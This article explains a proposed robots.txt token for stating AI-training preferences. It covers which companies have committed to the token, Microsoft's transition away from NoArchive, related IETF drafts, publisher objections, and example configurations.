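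The new group is a request about training and doesn't stop a crawler from fetching a page. It is useful mainly because it applies to pages collected by Googlebot and Bingbot, which few sites can do without.

### How the token works

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. The operator writes an ordinary group but puts a "policy token" where a crawler's name would normally go. This is Kelley's example:

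```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Here the operator uses "Disallow" to ask companies not to train on a page, whichever crawler fetched it. In a group for GPTBot, the same line would ask the crawler not to fetch the page. The paths work as they do elsewhere in robots.txt. The page /tides.html matches only the "Disallow" line, so the operator objects to training on it. The page /press-kit/logo.html matches both lines, and the "Allow" line applies because its path is longer. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes Kelley's explanation that the "Allow" line expresses a preference in favour of training on the press kit.

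Many sites already have a group that closes everything to all crawlers:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk group does not count as a training preference because it can never match the token, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A crawler that finds no group under its own name falls back on the asterisk group. If the token worked the same way, rules that operators wrote for other reasons would become statements about training. A shop that closes its search-results pages to save server capacity would seem to object to training on those pages and to welcome it on all the others. A training crawler that obeys the asterisk group still stays out of the pages it closes, so the missing preference matters mainly for copies that a company gets by another route.

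If robots.txt has no group for the token, the site has stated no preference. Kelley notes that no robots.txt file had such a group when he published the draft. Omitting the group differs from including it with "Allow: /", which states a preference in favour. If the site states no preference, what a company may do with its pages depends on the company's own policy and on the law, such as the EU's rules on reserving rights.

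The token's odd name follows the existing rules for crawler names, which permit letters, hyphens and underscores, so software that reads robots.txt can handle its group like a crawler's. As with Google-Extended, no client sends the name to a server, so a server rule blocking it would have no effect.

### What each company has promised

The four companies have agreed to read the same lines, but they have announced different dates and will not all apply the lines to the same uses.

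| Company | Start | What a "Disallow" under the token covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | AI training, as in Kelley's draft |

Google's blog post gives the date only as 2027, but Rijo found "early 2027" in a note Google added to its crawler documentation the same day.

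#### Google

Google will treat a "Disallow" under the shared token as also applying to Google-Extended, unless robots.txt names Google-Extended. Schwartz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Because Google-Extended also covers grounding, a site that uses the shared token only to refuse training will lose its links in the Gemini app too, though its place in Google Search will not change.

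An operator who wants to keep those links can write a separate group:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

Sasson recommends an explicit "Allow" for sites that value Gemini's answers. But Google-Extended controls both grounding and training, and Google offers no way to allow only one, so the "Allow" also lets Google train on the site.

#### Microsoft

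Microsoft will use the shared token for training and a separate, new setting on individual pages for grounding, which it will allow by default. A middle option, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft use a page to support answers in its own products, such as Copilot, but not in Web IQ, a grounding service it sells to other businesses.

A site owner can also set the training preference for a single page, using a tag in the page's code or a header in the server's reply. This setting will override robots.txt for that page, which could help people whose web host lets them edit their pages but not robots.txt.

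#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply alongside the token. It does not explain what will happen if the two conflict, such as when a site disallows training under the token but allows GPTBot. It also does not define "foundational" training, a term that could leave out fine-tuning, but it has promised more details when it implements the signal. Until then, Sasson advises operators to keep their GPTBot rules consistent with the token.

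Kelley made Anthropic's commitment in a message to an IETF mailing list, where he wrote that the company had started implementing support and that it would take time to reach all of its services. Sasson reported on 1 November that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not yet honour the token, so an operator who adds it now still needs the rules for individual crawlers.

### When Microsoft retires NoArchive

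Site owners have used two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit Microsoft's use of their pages for training and grounding. Microsoft will retire these tags on 1 March 2027. Sasson and Rijo, who both worked from Microsoft's own post, give that date, and it agrees with the timeline in Schwartz (2026), *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Abu-Fadel (2026), summarizing a Digiday report in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, gives 1 February instead, probably confusing the end of the old tags with the start of the new preferences.

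| Date | Change at Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites still using the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences as it crawls |
| 1 March 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting as AI opt-outs |
| 30 September 2027 | The temporary preferences expire |

Some sites could lose the old protection before March. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, one of which is the shared token, it disregards every NoArchive and NoCache tag there. Suppose a newspaper uses NoArchive to keep its articles out of Copilot's answers and adds the token to robots.txt in December. When Microsoft starts reading the token in February, it will ignore the newspaper's NoArchive tags. The token doesn't cover grounding, so unless the newspaper has also set a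 grounding preference, Microsoft will allow its articles in AI answers by default.

### The IETF's own drafts and Content Signals

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Kelley's has no formal standing there. It expires on 3 May 2027 unless he updates it or the IETF takes it further. The IETF already has a working group on the subject, AI Preferences (AIPREF), set up nearly two years ago. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the group has adopted two other drafts, which means its participants broadly agreed to pursue them.

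One of these, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines the uses that a site can allow or refuse. According to Cooper, the participants have nearly settled the definition of AI training and, after more heated discussion, have mostly agreed on one for search. They are still arguing about a broader category for AI uses outside training, such as grounding. Kelley uses only the group's definition of training.

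The second adopted draft, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), specifies how to put these preferences in robots.txt. It adds a new line, Content-Usage, to the groups that operators already write for crawlers. A refusal of training on a whole site would look roughly like this:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

With this format, an operator can give each crawler its own preferences, and the group can add further uses once it has defined them. But robots.txt software must first be updated to read the new line. Google's parser, for instance, drops lines it does not recognise. Cooper considers compatibility with existing software the main advantage of Kelley's token, since many crawlers can already read a robots.txt group under a new name. Their owners still have to write the code that acts on it.

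Cloudflare had earlier proposed a similar line of its own, called Content Signals:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) set out this proposal as a draft, and that version expired on 4 April 2026. An operator can use the Content-Signal line to allow search and refuse training in one place, as many sites want to do. However, the companies behind the October announcements committed to Kelley's token, so a site that has only a Content-Signal line needs to add the token too.

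Publishers already had many ways to object. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, counts at least ten independent mechanisms, including site-wide files, headers and labels inside images, and notes that they sometimes conflict. Kelley's token is another, but few of the others have had four of the largest AI companies promise to read them on the same day. Cooper thinks this support could make the token the usual signal in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

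### Objections from publishers

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, objects that the proposal treats training as permitted until a publisher opts out. Kelley's wording is more neutral, since a site without the token has stated no preference. But the practical effect is close to what Springer describes, because a company that trains on any page without an objection will train on the pages of everyone who has never heard of the token. Treating a missing token as a refusal would protect those people, but it would also attribute an objection to owners who do not mind. Companies would be unlikely to adopt that default voluntarily, so it probably has to come from legislation.

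Paul Bannister is chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites. He called the token "window dressing", pointing out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is the most serious gap, because a site's text could still be used for training through somebody else's copy after the site opts out. The token is still better suited to closing this gap than a rule for a named crawler, because an objection to training on /tides.html can apply to a copy made by any crawler, while a line that disallows GPTBot does not cover a copy made by CCBot. The developers of the open model Apertus showed that this is feasible by checking current robots.txt files and filtering old data accordingly, but OpenAI did not promise to do the same in its announcement. Even if it did, a copy of the page on another website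 would fall under the other site's robots.txt.

Meta has not committed to the token, though a spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Sasson's site reports that Meta's commercial terms of 30 October give the company the right to crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products. Amazon, Apple, xAI and ByteDance were not part of the October announcements either. OpenAI has encouraged other companies to join, but for now an operator still has to name these companies' crawlers in robots.txt or block them at the server. Only a server block is likely to work against ByteDance's Bytespider, which ignored robots.txt in both field studies of 2025.

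Springer also said that the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. The history of robots.txt weakens this objection. Crawlers followed the convention for 28 years before the IETF published a standard in 2022, and experience with a working system can improve a standard. Google says the proposal reflects feedback from publishers, civil society groups and regulators. But Kelley submitted the draft on the same day as the announcements, so the working group could not discuss it before the companies committed to it. If millions of sites adopt the proposal, the group will find it hard to choose anything incompatible.

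Cooper finds it notable that the token has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, both support the token. They could have offered sites a simple way to allow search but refuse training. She adds that the industry's attention has shifted from training to the use of pages when a model answers. The token does little for a publisher whose main worry is losing readers to AI answers, except at Google, where it also covers grounding in the Gemini app. It does not cover AI Overviews, which have their own setting in Search Console.

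Google answers that site owners can benefit from the working group's definition of training while the discussion of other uses continues. That is reasonable, but it leaves for later the uses on which publishers and search companies disagree most. Bannister himself thinks the token is worth having as one of the many controls that publishers need.

### The 0.15 percent figure

ScalePost, a company that measures visibility in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to them, only 0.15 percent of which were for robots.txt. Adding a new request to robots.txt may seem pointless if the companies' crawlers rarely fetch it.

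The percentage sounds worse than the underlying number:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000

That averages about 1,000 requests for robots.txt per property per day over 50 properties and 30 days. If the four companies ran five crawlers each, and every crawler read the file once a day, in line with the standard, a site with one hostname would receive only 20 requests a day. Large publishers often have several hostnames, each with its own robots.txt, but at that rate 1,000 requests a day would cover 50 hostnames.

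A crawler that fully obeys robots.txt can also have a much lower percentage. If it reads the file once and then fetches 10,000 pages that the operator allows, the file accounts for about 0.01 percent of its requests, one-fifteenth of ScalePost's figure. The percentage falls as a crawler fetches more pages, whether or not it follows the rules. On GreyNoise's sensors, which have little content to collect, robots.txt made up 12 percent of the real ClaudeBot's traffic.

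The average does not show that the crawlers comply, either. One crawler may read robots.txt every few minutes while another never does, and the total may include user-triggered fetchers whose operators do not promise to follow it. To find violations, ScalePost would have to count verified crawlers' requests for pages that robots.txt disallowed to them. Even that count would not detect violations of the shared token, because a company may fetch a page and still respect the site owner's objection to training on it.

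### Using the token with a server block

An operator can refuse training crawlers at the server and state the preference in robots.txt as well:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
Disallow: /
```

The server rule must exempt robots.txt, because GPTBot cannot read the token if the server returns a 403 for the file. The site has then stated no preference that GPTBot can read. Another OpenAI crawler might still read the file, but OpenAI has not said whether its crawlers will share the contents with each other.

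For crawlers that only collect training data, the server rule does more than the token. Sasson points out that a training crawler can respect the token and still request every page, so the token does not reduce the load on the server. The operator also can't tell from the log whether a company ignored the token, because that happens later, when the company assembles its data. By contrast, if GPTBot ignores an ordinary "Disallow" line, the forbidden request appears in the log.

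The token is most useful for Googlebot and Bingbot, which the operator wants to admit for search. Google already offered a training opt-out through Google-Extended, so for Google the token mainly saves a line in robots.txt. For Microsoft, it will be the first training opt-out in robots.txt. From 1 February, a site can admit Bingbot and ask Microsoft not to train on what it collects. A site that relies on NoArchive should set its grounding preference before adding the token.

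OpenAI may use copies made by its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for training if a site also allows GPTBot. The token could also settle uncertainty about how those copies are used. An operator who blocks GPTBot at the server but allows OAI-SearchBot can use the token to object to training on the search crawler's copy too. Whether the objection applies to that copy will depend on implementation details that OpenAI has yet to publish.
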